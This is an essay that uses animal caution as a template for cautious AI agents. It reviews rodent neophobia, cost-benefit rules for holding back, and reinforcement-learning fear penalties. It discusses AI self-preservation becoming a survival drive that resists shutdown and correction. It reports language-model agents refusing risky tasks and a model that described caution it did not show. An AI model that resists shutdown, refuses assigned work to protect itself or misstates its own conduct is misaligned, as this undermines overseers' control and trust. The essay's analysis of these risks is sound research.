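# Self-preservation as a template for cautious AI agents

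## What animal caution protects

Self-preservation is the tendency of living things to avoid injury and death. In animals, much of it takes the form of caution. When an outcome is uncertain and may be bad, an animal holds back, slows down or gathers information before it acts. Artificial agents (computer systems that sense their surroundings and choose actions) can lack this caution entirely. In *Of Mice and Machines*, Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) put mice in an arena with a robot predator and trained simulated agents in a copy of the same setup. The mice waited near the entrance and kept to the walls, while the agents went straight for the goal. The team then changed the training to make the agents behave more like the mice.

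It seems useful for a machine to slow down when it doesn't know what it is dealing with. But a mouse slows down to protect its own life, and a machine that protected itself in the same way might resist when people wanted to switch it off. How serious this conflict is depends on what animal caution protects and how much of it a designer has to copy.

### How animals meet the unfamiliar

Rats show neophobia, an aversion to new things, towards food. Modlinska and Stryjek (2016), in *Food Neophobia in Wild Rats (Rattus norvegicus) Inhabiting a Changeable Environment*, describe the usual sequence. The rat stretches its neck towards the new food, inspects it with its whiskers, sniffs, takes a small sample and moves away. It eats more later if it feels no ill effects, but if it falls ill within several hours, it avoids that food from then on. According to *The Norway rat, from an obnoxious pest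 to a laboratory pet*, this avoidance often limits the effectiveness of traditional pest control.

In *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia*, Miller, Šlipogor and colleagues (2025) offered familiar food to 1,439 birds of 136 species, sometimes with a strange object beside it, and timed how long each bird took to touch the food. Overall, birds took longer when the object was present, and the delay was greater in migratory species than in non-migratory ones, and in species with narrow diets than in generalists. A bird that avoids new things also misses out on new food and nesting sites.

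In an unfamiliar open space, rodents and fish keep to the edges. *Approach–Avoidance Conflict Paradigms in Animal and Human Studies of Anxiety* reports that anti-anxiety drugs bring rodents out into the middle. Many animals freeze under a moderate threat from a predator. *Freeze for action* describes this as attentive immobility, in which the animal is harder to spot, its heart slows and its perception sharpens.

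Approach in stages is the best documented of these habits, largely through *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction* (Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues, 2022). The researchers let 26 mice get used to an open arena, then added a new object and tracked each mouse's nose and tail by camera. At first every mouse approached nose first, kept its tail behind it, and retreated. Some mice later began to expose their tails to the object, which the researchers read as a sign that they had moved from assessment to engagement, but others never did. In a further experiment, mice that met a familiar object where they did not expect it made the same careful first approach but relaxed much sooner.

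In another group of mice, the researchers also destroyed the dopamine neurons that reach the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain. These mice still began with the careful approach, but later exposed their tails more often than mice with the neurons intact. Akiti and colleagues explain this with a model in which the brain first guesses how dangerous a new thing is from how physically striking it is, then corrects the guess with experience. An animal cannot safely start from zero and wait to find out, because "death or significant injury prevent learning". But a mouse whose first guess is high enough stops approaching, so it never discovers that the object is harmless.

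### When holding back pays

All this hesitation costs food and time, so it can pay only under certain conditions. The basic rule is to hold back when

p × L > B

where p is the probability that acting leads to harm, L is the size of the loss if it does, and B is the benefit of acting, which the animal gives up by holding back.

Small probabilities can be enough to satisfy the rule. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, gives the example of an animal that hears a noise which may or may not be a lion. Running away costs 100 calories. A lion attack costs 10,000. If running gives complete protection, it pays whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 100 divided by 10,000, or 1%. (The 100 calories do the work of B here: they are what the animal saves by carrying on as before.)

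If the animal hears 1,000 such noises, each with a 2% chance of being a lion, running every time uses 100,000 calories. Ignoring them all leads to about 20 attacks and a loss of 200,000 calories. The animal should therefore run every time, even though about 980 of the 1,000 runs will be false alarms. For noises at the 1% threshold, 99% of runs are false alarms, which is the figure Nesse gives. That share falls as the evidence of a lion gets stronger.

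People put up with a smoke detector that goes off over burnt toast because they do not want one that misses a fire. Nesse applies the same reasoning to pain, cough, vomiting and anxiety. On this view, a panic attack is an emergency response that occurs when there is no emergency. So a high rate of false alarms does not by itself show that a cautious system is badly tuned.

It does not show that the system is well tuned either. The result depends on the response using little energy, the danger being large and the response working. If running saved the animal only half the time, the threshold in Nesse's example would double to 2%. If the loss were 500 calories instead of 10,000, it would rise to 20%. Better information helps in every case. An animal that can tell lions from wind more reliably can cut its false alarms without taking more risk, and sniffing food before eating it helps in the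 same way.

Real animals seem to respond to these quantities, at least in the right direction. *Should I stay, or should I go* recounts that biologists have long modelled animals as fleeing a predator at the point where the disadvantages of staying equal those of fleeing. *Can we use antipredator behavior theory to predict wildlife responses* describes a later version, in which the animal weights the disadvantages of staying by its estimate of the chance of attack, based on the predator's distance and speed. Hunger plausibly raises the benefit of acting. *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling* reports that nine hungry mice spent longer at a new object than eight sated ones, and spent more of that time with their tails exposed. The groups were small, but the effect is in the direction the rule predicts.

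The probability of danger matters as well. Where things change all the time, newness is a weak sign of danger. Modlinska and Stryjek put out spiced food pellets for a wild rat colony on a cluttered farm near Warsaw. The rats hesitated on the first day, but by the third they no longer did.

### Trigger, response and loss

Any cautious system has three parts. The *trigger* is what sets off the caution. The *response* is what the agent then does, such as waiting, retreating, looking more closely or asking somebody. The *loss* is the harm to be avoided, and in particular who would suffer it. For a mouse in the arena, the trigger is a striking, unfamiliar object, the response is a nose-first approach and a quick retreat, and the loss is the mouse's own injury or death.

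These occur together in the mouse, but a designer could build in any one without the others. A security camera that flags unfamiliar objects in a log detects novelty but does not hold back in response. A delivery robot that slows at every doorway, whatever is behind it, is cautious without being sensitive to novelty. An agent could also be penalized heavily for damage to itself without being especially wary of new things, in which case it would learn about each danger by being damaged.

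The loss matters most here, and it can be a loss to someone other than the cautious agent. In a smoke detector, smoke is the trigger and the alarm is the response, but the loss is the house and the people asleep in it. Designers set its sensitivity to protect them rather than the detector itself. Similarly, a pharmacist who sees an unusual dose and phones the doctor before filling the prescription is protecting the patient's life rather than her own.

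In *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, Shen et al. make the same separation with a mathematical model of the mice. They sorted the 26 animals that Akiti and colleagues had filmed into 12 brave, 5 intermediate and 9 timid mice, and fitted the model to them. The simulated mouse has a belief about how likely a predator is to detect it, a degree of risk aversion (how heavily it weighs the worst outcomes), and a reward for exploring. It also imagines a predator finding and killing it, although no predator was ever in the arena. A careful approach yields less information but leaves a better chance of escape.

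In the model, the animal's own death enters the calculation only once, as a penalty attached to one imagined outcome. A modeler could replace it with an injury to somebody else and leave the rest of the calculation unchanged. This doesn't show that a mouse's brain is divided into such separate parts.

Shen et al. also found that they could not cleanly separate pessimism about predators from a strong aversion to risk, because either can make a mouse timid. It can be just as hard to tell from an agent's behavior which loss it is avoiding. For example, a robot that stops short of a pedestrian may be protecting the pedestrian or itself.

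The parts do depend on each other in one respect, because the size of the possible loss sets the threshold for reacting. In Nesse's example, an animal runs at a 1% chance of a lion because an attack would be a hundred times as harmful as running. A designer who copies a mouse's jumpiness but changes what is at stake has to work out again how jumpy the agent should be.

Caution is *self-directed* when the agent is trying to avoid damage to itself or its own end, and *other-directed* when it is trying to avoid harm to someone else.

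### Survival is usually a means

People often say that caution evolved for the sake of survival. Strictly speaking this is wrong. Natural selection favours whatever passes on more of an individual's genes, and relatives carry many of the same genes. The standard measure is *inclusive fitness*, which Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, explain as the effect of an individual's behaviour on its own number of offspring plus its effect on the offspring of others, weighted by how closely related they are. From this comes Hamilton's rule: selection favours helping when

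r × b > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient and r is their relatedness, one half for full siblings and one eighth for cousins. An animal that gives up one offspring so that a sibling can raise three more comes out ahead (1.5 against 1). For a cousin it would come out behind (0.375 against 1).

Biologists still disagree about the details, though neither side thinks that selection maximises survival. Fromhage and colleagues want to replace the measure with "folk inclusive fitness", which adds back the costs and benefits an individual receives from its social partners. Wild and West reply that the supposed problems with the measure rest on a misunderstanding, and that crediting a helper with both the help it gives and the help it gets overstates the advantage of helping.

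The males of *Antechinus*, a genus of small Australian marsupials, are a clear counterexample to the idea that natural selection is for staying alive. They mate over a few days at the age of 11 months and die within two or three weeks, whether or not they have mated successfully. Stress hormones shut down their immune systems, and their tissues break down. According to *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals*, only castrated males can survive.

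In less drastic cases, an animal's caution varies with its reproductive prospects. The *asset-protection principle*, summarised in *Body mass and sex, but not breeding condition and season*, is that an animal that can expect more future offspring should be more cautious because it has more to lose. Poon and Crampton (2026), in *Life stage shapes condition-dependent foraging under predation risk in an electric fish*, tested a version of this on the sand knifefish, an Amazonian species that lives for up to two years and breeds in a single season at the end of its life. These fish hide in the sand when the moon is bright, which reduces their feeding time by about a quarter.

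Under artificial full moons, adults in poor condition stayed active longer than adults in good condition. Juveniles showed no such pattern. Poon and Crampton explain that a thin adult has little time left to build up reserves before its only chance to breed, so safety is worth less to it than food. For parents with young, the offspring's survival also directly affects how much risk is worth taking, and some animals protect others at serious risk to themselves.

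For an animal, L is ultimately a loss of inclusive fitness. Death is usually the largest part of that loss, because a dead animal cannot have more offspring or help its relatives. But this describes what selection favoured, which need not match anything in the animal's mind. Wild and West say only that organisms look *as if* they were built to maximise fitness. In Akiti and colleagues' model, the mouse's initial alarm comes from how striking the object is, and the mouse needs no concept of death or descendants.

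A software agent has no biological offspring or relatives to protect, which complicates using animal self-preservation as a template. If a designer copies an animal's fear of death but not the purposes it served, self-preservation may become an end in itself for the machine rather than a means.

### Agents, reward and shutdown

An animal gets its losses from evolution. An artificial agent gets them, to a large extent, from the people who train it. In *reinforcement learning* the agent tries out actions and receives a *reward*, a number that scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. Formally, the aim is to maximise the expected value of

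r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In Han and colleagues' simulated arena the agent got +1 for reaching the goal uncaught and −1 when the predator caught it. Nothing in the formula refers to the agent's own existence. If its destruction is to count as a loss, that has to come in through the rewards.

Some agents also learn a *world model*, which predicts what will happen if the agent takes a given action. The agent can then compare plans before it acts, much as the simulated mouse of Shen et al. considers a death that never happens.

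*Shutdown* means that people switch an AI system off, and *correction* means that they change its goals, training or instructions. An agent is *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists both, without manipulating the people who decide. Corrigibility matters because designers make mistakes, and an agent that resists correction makes those mistakes permanent.

If designers copy animal caution directly, so that an agent guards against its own end, does the agent acquire a *survival drive* (a motive to keep existing that does not depend on any further goal)? Does it then resist shutdown and correction, and which harms does it fail to notice? Can an agent instead be cautious on behalf of others without caring whether it survives? Would such an agent let people switch it off even while it was protecting someone?

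## Artificial agents trained to fear death

Machines that look after themselves are older than reinforcement learning. Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, recalls Ashby's Homeostat, which kept its own internal state stable, and Walter's small robots, which explored a room and went back to a charging station to refill their batteries. Yoshida's own proposal is to make survival the agent's entire reward. At each step the agent receives

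r = log P(alive at the next step)

The chance of surviving a whole run is the product of the chances at each step. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum of rewards, which reinforcement learning can then maximise. (Strictly, the agent maximises a lower bound on the logarithm of its chance of survival.)

Yoshida's test agent operates on a nine-square grid. It loses one point of battery charge per step and gains five by eating the right object. At 60 points it is certain to survive the next step, so its reward is 0. At 20 points its chance of survival is about 20% and its reward is about −1.6. The agent is a simple homeostatic agent, meaning that it scores best by keeping an internal variable near a set value. It also has a built-in survival drive, because its reward depends only on its chance of survival.

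Few designers want a machine whose only goal is to survive. Most later work adds fear to an agent that already has a task.

### Intrinsic fear

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) addresses the tendency of deep Q-networks, agents best known for playing video games, to repeat disasters they had learned to avoid. A deep Q-network uses a store of past experiences to learn Q(s, a), an estimate of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. Once the agent becomes good at avoiding a disaster, examples of the disaster drop out of the store. Its estimates then drift, and it makes the same mistake again. A larger penalty doesn't help, because it disappears from the store with the examples. Lipton and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians every so often to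 keep its training from fading.

They added a second network, the fear model F, which predicts the probability of a catastrophe within a fixed number of steps. The fear model has its own permanent store of the situations that came just before each catastrophe. Training then moves the agent's estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

where s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and λ sets the strength of the fear.

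In one test, a player on a hill earns more the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. The ordinary agent quickly learned to stay on the hill, but with further training it started walking towards the edge every time. All the agents with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. Results on Atari games were more mixed. In *Seaquest*, the fearful agent scored more points than the ordinary one but died about as often.

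Lipton and colleagues also proved that adding fear lowers the average reward only slightly where danger is avoidable. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy for the task enters dangerous situations with a probability of at most ε, the reduction is at most λε. For λ = 0.5 and ε = 1%, the bound is 0.005 per step. The guarantee is much weaker for a firefighting robot, because its job takes it into danger.

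The fear model learns to predict whichever events people label as catastrophes. They could label injuries to pedestrians, but in the Atari experiments Lipton and colleagues labelled the loss of the agent's own lives.

### Mice and a simulated agent in the same arena

In the robot-predator experiment by Han and colleagues, eight thirsty mice crossed a hexagonal arena full of obstacles to reach water. When the robot had a mouse in view, it drove to where the mouse had last been. When it didn't, it picked a hidden spot at random and searched there. If the robot came within 27.5 cm of a mouse, the mouse counted as captured and was punished with a blast of air. The simulated agent, TD-MPC2, uses a learned world model to plan three steps ahead, each a quarter of a second long. Like the mice, it could detect the predator only when nothing blocked the view.

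The mice and the agent reached the goal without capture at similar rates, 86% and about 80% of runs, but they behaved very differently. The mice visited 77% of the arena and the agent 21.3%, and the places they visited overlapped by only 20.9%. About 70% of the mouse paths followed the walls, while none of the agent's did. A mouse learned to avoid the robot after one air blast, whereas the agent typically needed several.

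Han and colleagues describe the agent as lacking a self-preservation instinct. Some of its haste may reflect the rewards they chose, since the penalty for capture was no larger than the reward for reaching the goal. But the penalty for delay was also small. They used a discount factor of 0.995 per step, so seven extra steps would reduce a reward of +1 by only about 3%. Waiting would have raised the agent's expected return if it prevented capture in even one or two runs out of a hundred. Either waiting helped less than that in the simulation, or the agent never learned that it helped.

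### Making the agent more like a mouse

Han and colleagues first changed the experiences the agent learns from. In short trials, the agent learned best when bad experiences made up half of each training batch. In the longer runs, they instead relied mainly on multiplying the penalties in those experiences by 200. Smaller factors had little effect on behavior, and larger ones slowed training.

A large penalty for capture imitates what an animal loses by dying. Suppose the agent can either go for a goal worth +1 or stay put and get nothing. If the penalty for capture is −1, going has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of capture is below 50%. If the penalty is −200, the chance must be below 1 in 201, or about 0.5%. With the −200 penalty, the agent took more varied paths and kept closer to the walls than it did with −1, but it still did not wait at the entrance as the mice did.

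Han and colleagues tried to get the agent to wait by penalizing surprise. They borrowed a method called SMiRL, which is meant to make an agent prefer predictable situations, and measured surprise by the error in the world model's predictions. The agent still walked straight in, and the surprise penalty cancelled much of the improvement that the amplified penalties had brought. Han and colleagues attribute this to the surprise penalty treating all surprises alike. It penalizes an unexpected escape from danger as much as the unexpected arrival of a predator, so it can discourage moves towards safety.

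The method could also have failed because of a sign error in the code. The paper gives the added reward as −log p, where p is the probability of the situation. This value is highest for the least likely situations, so an agent that maximised it would seek out surprises. The paper describes the term as a penalty, so the printed sign is probably a slip in the notation, but the code could contain the same error.

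What worked was a penalty on the variance of the action values. Training moves the agent's estimate for its current action towards

r + γ [ Q(s′, π(s′)) − α Var(Q(s′, a)) ]

where π(s′) is the action the agent would choose in the next situation and α sets the strength of the penalty. To calculate the variance, Han and colleagues sampled 400 actions evenly from everything the agent could do, had five networks estimate the value of each, and took the variance of all the estimates together. They set α at 0.1 for one agent and 0.2 for another.

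Suppose an agent has just two actions. On open floor with no predator near, the actions might be worth 0.9 and 0.8, which gives a variance of 0.0025. Next to the predator, one action might lead to the goal (+1) and the other to capture (−200), which gives a variance of about 10,100. Han and colleagues capped the variance at 1,000 to keep training stable. The agent therefore learns to avoid situations where a wrong move would be disastrous, for example by hanging back at the entrance. The variance also rises when the five networks' estimates differ, which tends to happen where the agent has little experience.

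An agent trained with both the amplified penalties and the variance penalty behaved much more like the mice:

| | Standard agent | Modified agent | Mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal without capture | about 80% | no figure | 86% |
| Overlap with the places mice visited | 20.9% | 86.1% | – |
| Runs that began with waiting | 0% | 32.4% | 27.7% |
| Average steps per run | 7.09 | 13.89 | 14.04 |

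Waiting here means moving less than a tenth of the arena's width during the first six steps. The figures on waiting and run length are better evidence of caution than the overlap, which counts only whether both mice and agents visited a place, not how often. Han and colleagues also pooled runs from the two modified agents, and combining agents with different settings could by itself widen the coverage. The modified agents still used the middle of the arena more than the mice did. Training was unstable, cautious behavior appeared only with particular settings, and Han and colleagues call the method a proof of concept.

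The table is missing the most important figure, the modified agent's success rate. Without it, there is no way to tell whether the robot caught the agent less often, so the agent may be no safer even though it looks more careful.

An agent can also copy the response more directly. Han and colleagues trained several agents on recordings of the mice, and one method, implicit Q-learning, reproduced the waiting. Two others reproduced the basic routes but not the waiting, apparently because they put too much weight on reward.

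### A language model in the arena

Han and colleagues also let ChatGPT control the simulated mouse, using a GPT-4 model that is now several generations old. At each step, the model received a picture of the arena and a description of the task, and had to give its next move and a one-line explanation. It entered without hesitation, much like the standard agent, and took evasive action only once the predator was visible, though its explanations included phrases such as "Moving cautiously towards the goal".

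The prompt makes it hard to tell whether the model talked about caution without being cautious. It contained a sample answer about avoiding obstacles and keeping away from places where the predator might be, so the model may just have been following the sample. The model was also asked to make a small move every time, with no mention of waiting, although the rules allowed a move of zero length. There were only a few trials because of the cost. The result is a reason not to take an agent's description of its own caution at face value, but it is weak evidence about today's models.

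### Fear of a death that gives no signal

In the arena, the agent received a penalty when the robot caught it, but a fatal mistake often ends the run without giving the agent any reward or penalty to learn from. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, tried to teach an agent to avoid such mistakes in advance, roughly as a parent warns a child about a hot stove.

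Their simulated agent had 150 steps to find a goal in an environment called Sidewalk, where certain places end the run without any penalty. The researchers trained a network with a memory to distinguish 38 short image sequences in which an agent moved towards a fatal place from 38 in which it moved elsewhere. As the agent explored, this network compared the agent's last few views with the examples and estimated the probability that it was heading for danger. Whenever the probability passed a threshold, the agent received a penalty.

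Runs lasted 115 steps on average without fear, 129 with a threshold of 0.25, 135 with 0.60 and 108 with 0.95. Sanchez and colleagues compare the low threshold to generalized anxiety disorder, because the agent gets a penalty for movements that only vaguely resemble the examples and so stays well away from anything like them. The results fit this comparison poorly. The researchers expected the longest runs at the low threshold but found them at the middle one, though the difference between the two is within the spread of the results. At the high threshold, the agent died sooner on average than it did without fear.

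All of these agents failed at the task. Their average task reward was 0.001 or less at every threshold, compared with 0.769 for a method that relied on a known optimal policy. Agents with the low and middle thresholds survived longer but mostly didn't reach the goal, which is an extreme case of hesitation hurting performance.

An older version of the method, which reacted to single images instead of sequences, always gave the agent at least a small penalty. Runs fell to 61 steps, about half the length of runs without fear. Because the penalties stopped when the run ended, the agent did best by ending it quickly, and it learned to seek out the death that Sanchez and colleagues had meant it to avoid. Training with a fear signal teaches an agent to reduce the penalty, and whether that helps it survive depends on how the designer sets the rewards and penalties.

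The 38 examples of danger could instead show harm to someone else. But the network learns whatever distinguishes the two sets of examples, which may not be the danger itself. Sanchez and colleagues warn that unbalanced examples could bias the agent's behavior against a group of people, and they advise against using the method in critical infrastructure.

### Fear in vehicles and robots

More recent systems imitate other parts of animal fear. In *Brain-SAD*, Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a driving system that predicts how nearby vehicles will move and turns the predicted risk of a collision into a fear signal. Mild fear adds a penalty to ordinary planning, while strong fear switches the car to emergency maneuvers such as hard braking.

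Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, copied something closer to neophobia. Their fear signal is

F = βc + (1 − β)σ

where c is the predicted probability of a safety violation, σ is the world model's uncertainty and β sets the balance between them. When F passes a threshold, the agent hands control to an expert, which may be a human operator, a fixed program or another trained agent. The threshold falls when events have not matched the world model's predictions, so the agent asks for help sooner in strange surroundings. In scenarios with deliberately dangerous traffic that it had not met in training, the agent crashed in 13.2% of cases, against 43.8% for a standard agent.

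Other designs explicitly aim to protect the machine. Usai and Rizzo (2025), in *A Neuro-Inspired Control Architecture to Enhance Robot Self-Preservation and Adaptation*, modelled a robot controller on the brain's fast route for reacting to threats. According to Politecnico di Torino's *Robots that learn to fear for better risk assessment* (2025), the robot stayed about 3.1 meters away from moving hazards in simulation, while two conventional designs came within 0.3 and 0.8 meters.

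Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, gave agents a kind of pain, a signal that rises with the strain an activity puts on the body. In a simulation of 2,000 floor layers' knees, workers who felt pain, remembered it and switched to gentler tasks lasted until age 59.6 on average instead of 55.2, and also got more work done. Workers who felt the pain but forgot it by the next day gained only about one of those 4.4 years, because they kept going back to harmful tasks that didn't hurt at the moment. Maass also proves that pain is worth having only where a threat is hard to predict for the individual, easy to avoid and harmful to ignore, which is close to the rule for when an animal should hold back.

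### Whose harm the numbers count

The amplified penalties in the mouse experiment mimic the loss an animal suffers when it is caught. Han and colleagues multiplied the penalty for the agent's own capture by 200, so the agent became cautious about harm to itself.

The variance penalty mainly serves to trigger caution. Q is a forecast of total reward, and the formula works the same way whether that reward falls when the agent gets caught or when a pedestrian gets hurt. If Q counted injuries to pedestrians, its variance would jump when a child ran into the road, and a car could learn to slow down near schools without being rewarded for protecting itself.

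This kind of caution would not transfer perfectly to artificial agents, because the penalty applies wherever the agent's choice matters a lot, including where the agent could do some good. Suppose a robot can stand by a pond where somebody is drowning, and the death counts as −50. One action saves the person (0) and the other doesn't (−50), so the variance is 625 and, with α = 0.1, the penalty is 62.5. If the robot stays away, the person drowns whatever it does, so the variance is zero and the value is −50. The robot therefore prefers to stay away, because the penalty for being at the pond is larger than the 50 it could gain by saving the person. It makes sense for a mouse to avoid every situation in which one wrong move is fatal, but a lifeguard has to be in such situations.

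These experiments provide little evidence about how a fearful agent would treat others. The arena held one prey, one predator and some obstacles, and in Sidewalk nobody else could come to harm. Mice sometimes bait the robot, drawing its attention before they retreat, and Han and colleagues are interested in agents that could do the same. If there were a second mouse in the arena, baiting could lead the robot to it without changing the agent's reward. Hu and colleagues included a pedestrian who steps out from in front of a parked truck, but the agent lost 10 points for any collision, whether with the pedestrian or the truck.

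Han, Sanchez, Lipton, Hu and their colleagues also did not test whether a fearful agent would resist shutdown. The agent in the arena received ten numbers describing its own position, the robot's position when visible, the distance to the goal and whether it had just been caught. None of these represented an operator or an off switch, so the agent had no way to resist shutdown, and its failure to do so is no evidence that it would accept being turned off. It is also unclear whether a learned fear of capture would extend to shutdown in an agent that knew about the switch.

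Hu and colleagues' driving agent comes closest to such a test, because it gives up control whenever its fear is high. But the agent's own fear signal triggers each handover, and nobody tried taking control while that signal was low and the agent was on course for its reward. That is when a person correcting a mistaken agent would most need it to give up control.

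## Which harms self-directed caution misses

A robot successfully trained to protect itself as well as a mouse does can still cause harm in two ways, even if nobody ever tries to switch it off. It may ignore dangers to people because those dangers don't threaten it, and it may stop being careful when its own prospects turn bad.

### Counting the wrong loss

A delivery robot is about to cross a busy loading bay. Completing the delivery is worth 1. There is a 0.1% chance that the crossing will damage the robot, a loss its designers set at 100, and a 5% chance that the robot will knock somebody down, a loss of 1,000. Under the rule for holding back, a self-directed robot compares only its own expected loss, 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, with the benefit of 1 and goes ahead. But the expected loss to the bystander is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, so it should have stopped.

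Making the robot more timid is a poor remedy. It would stop at the loading bay only if its designers valued damage to it at more than 1,000. It would then also refuse any equally valuable job with a slightly higher risk to itself, even in an empty warehouse where nobody could get hurt.

Self-directed caution can also move danger from the robot to people. Suppose a rough track runs around the loading bay. Nobody walks on the track, but the robot has a 0.5% chance of tipping over there. Its own expected loss is 0.5 on the track and 0.1 in the bay, so it chooses the bay, where people do walk. The better such a robot gets at protecting itself, the more often it will find routes that are safer for itself but more dangerous for people.

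A bomb-disposal robot makes the opposite mistake. If it has a 30% chance of being blown up, its expected loss is 0.3 × 100 = 30, far more than the 1 it gets for doing the job, so it refuses to go. But its operators bought it to take this risk. If a technician goes instead, with the same 30% chance of a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 300. The designers could raise the reward for defusing bombs above 30, but they would have to foresee every job in which the robot should be expendable.

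Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, saw refusals that look similar. They put language models in charge of agents on a grid, where an agent dies when its energy runs out, and told the models to fetch treasure. The prompts did not tell the agents to survive. GPT-4o complied every time when the route was safe, but only a third of the time when it led through lethal poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied. The reported percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six runs per model, and these models are now old. GPT-4o may also have turned back to complete the task rather than to protect itself, because a dead agent can't bring back treasure.

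### When the two risks coincide

One could reply that the same things often endanger both a robot and the people around it. A car that hits a pedestrian usually gets damaged, and a warehouse fire threatens both the robots and the staff. A robot that avoids collisions and fires to protect itself also protects people. Damage to the robot is also often easier to measure than harm to others.

Scaling up the robot's own loss can account for harm to bystanders as long as the two risks rise and fall in proportion. If every accident that does 1 unit of damage to the robot does 10 units of harm to bystanders, the designer can multiply the robot's loss by 11. But in the loading bay the expected loss to people is 500 times the robot's own, and on the rough track it is zero, so no single multiplier is right for both.

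The risk to a machine differs most obviously from the risk to people nearby when the machine is much tougher than they are. A truck can kill a cyclist and barely get scratched. Adding armor to a robot that is cautious only for its own sake would make it less careful around people, because a collision would damage it less. The risks also differ when the harm happens later or somewhere else, as when a cleaning robot leaves a fire door propped open. A software agent has no body to damage, so it can delete a hospital's records without any loss to itself.

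People can make an agent's harm to others a risk to the agent too by threatening to replace it if it does badly, much as an employee can be fired for mistakes. The threat works only if somebody notices the harm and the agent still has something to lose.

### Why a starving animal should gamble

An animal needs 10 units of food by nightfall or it will starve. It can take 8 units for certain, or an equal chance of 0 or 16, which also averages 8. It should gamble, because the certain 8 isn't enough to survive and the gamble gives it an even chance of living. If it needs only 6 units, it should take the certain 8, because that keeps it alive and the gamble would kill it half the time. The animal values its life just as much in both cases, but in the first it would starve without the gamble, so it loses nothing more if the gamble fails.

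This is the *energy-budget rule* of risk-sensitive foraging theory, in which "risk" means variability in the payoff. It began with an experiment that Caraco and colleagues published in 1980 on yellow-eyed juncos, a kind of songbird. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes how the birds chose between a feeder with a fixed number of seeds and one with a varying number but the same average. They preferred the fixed one when their energy budget was high and the varying one when it was low.

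Stephens then derived the rule mathematically for a small bird trying to survive a winter night. Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, give the bird's chance of survival as

P(survival) = 1 − Φ((R − μ) / σ)

where R is the energy it needs, μ is the reserve it can expect to have at dusk, σ is the spread around that expectation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If μ is above R, more spread lowers the chance of survival. If μ is below R, more spread raises it. For example, with μ = 8 and R = 10, increasing σ from 1 to 8 raises the chance of survival from about 2% to 40%. With R = 6, the same increase cuts it from about 98% to 60%.

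Clark's asset-protection principle also ties caution to the animal's state, but it doesn't need a threshold. Suppose a feeding trip carries a 2% chance of death and adds one to the number of offspring an animal can expect. An animal that already expects 10 offspring loses 0.2 of them on average by going, so the trip is worth it. One that expects 100 loses 2 on average and should stay home. According to *Asset protection in juvenile salmon* (Reinhardt, 2002), the model also predicts that animals should generally accept more danger from predators later in the foraging season.

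Caution based on self-preservation can fail to protect bystanders. A robot that treats a flat battery as its own death may stop for a child on a crossing when its battery is full but rush to the charger when the battery is nearly flat, even though the child is in the same danger either way.

### How well animals fit the rule

The evidence for the energy-budget rule is weak. In 2013 Kacelnik and El Mouden reviewed 35 studies that had manipulated animals' energy budgets. Lim and colleagues counted 10 that supported the rule and another 8 in which animals consistently avoided variable food, as Kacelnik and El Mouden's rival theory predicts. On that theory, animals' attitude to variability is a side effect of how they perceive amounts and has no survival value of its own.

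Lim and colleagues defend a weaker version of the rule. An animal whose expected reserves are far above what it needs will almost certainly survive whichever option it picks, so natural selection should not strongly favor either. The rule should hold only when expected reserves are near the threshold for survival, and should matter more for small birds in winter than for large animals that can miss a few meals. This version is plausible but hard to refute, because almost any preference away from the threshold is compatible with it.

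Results since then, and one from shortly before, are mixed. In *Risk-sensitive foraging in a tropical lizard*, Banerjee and Thaker (2025) offered lizards a dish that always held two mealworms and another that held either none or four. Well-fed lizards chose the constant dish 9.9 times on average and the variable one 7.3 times. Lizards that had gone 48 hours without food chose the constant dish 7.5 times and the variable one 10 times. The rule predicts this reversal, although the preference is mild. The two groups' body mass also changed by similar amounts, so the hungry lizards may not have been close to starving.

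In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, hunger had the opposite effect. Mice with enough food and water had no preference between a safe and a risky lever, but mice deprived of either avoided the risky one. *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* describes rats that avoided variable patches when the next patch was close and became indifferent when it was far away. This shift was in the predicted direction, but the rats never preferred the variable patches.

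The broader claim that badly fed animals accept more danger has better support. *Poor nutritional condition promotes high-risk behaviours* (Moran, Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues, 2021) combined 126 experiments on predators, unfamiliar things and exploration. Animals in poor condition took about 26% more risk on average (95% confidence interval 15% to 38%). The results varied a lot between species and situations, and there were some signs that journals had favored positive results. The analysis also could not determine whether the well-fed animals were protecting their prospects or the hungry ones were trying not to starve.

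People follow the rule fairly well when they are given an explicit threshold. *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking* (de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle, 2025) summarizes laboratory games in which players need a minimum number of points to get paid. Players tend to take more risks below the minimum and fewer above it. In the paper's own survey of 472 British and French adults, willingness to gamble first fell and then rose as people felt less secure about their job, their home and avoiding destitution. There was no such pattern for income relative to living expenses.

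This kind of desperation may also harm other people. In the small-stakes game reported in *Desperation and inequality increase stealing*, falling below a threshold led players to steal from one another.

### Agents with a score to reach

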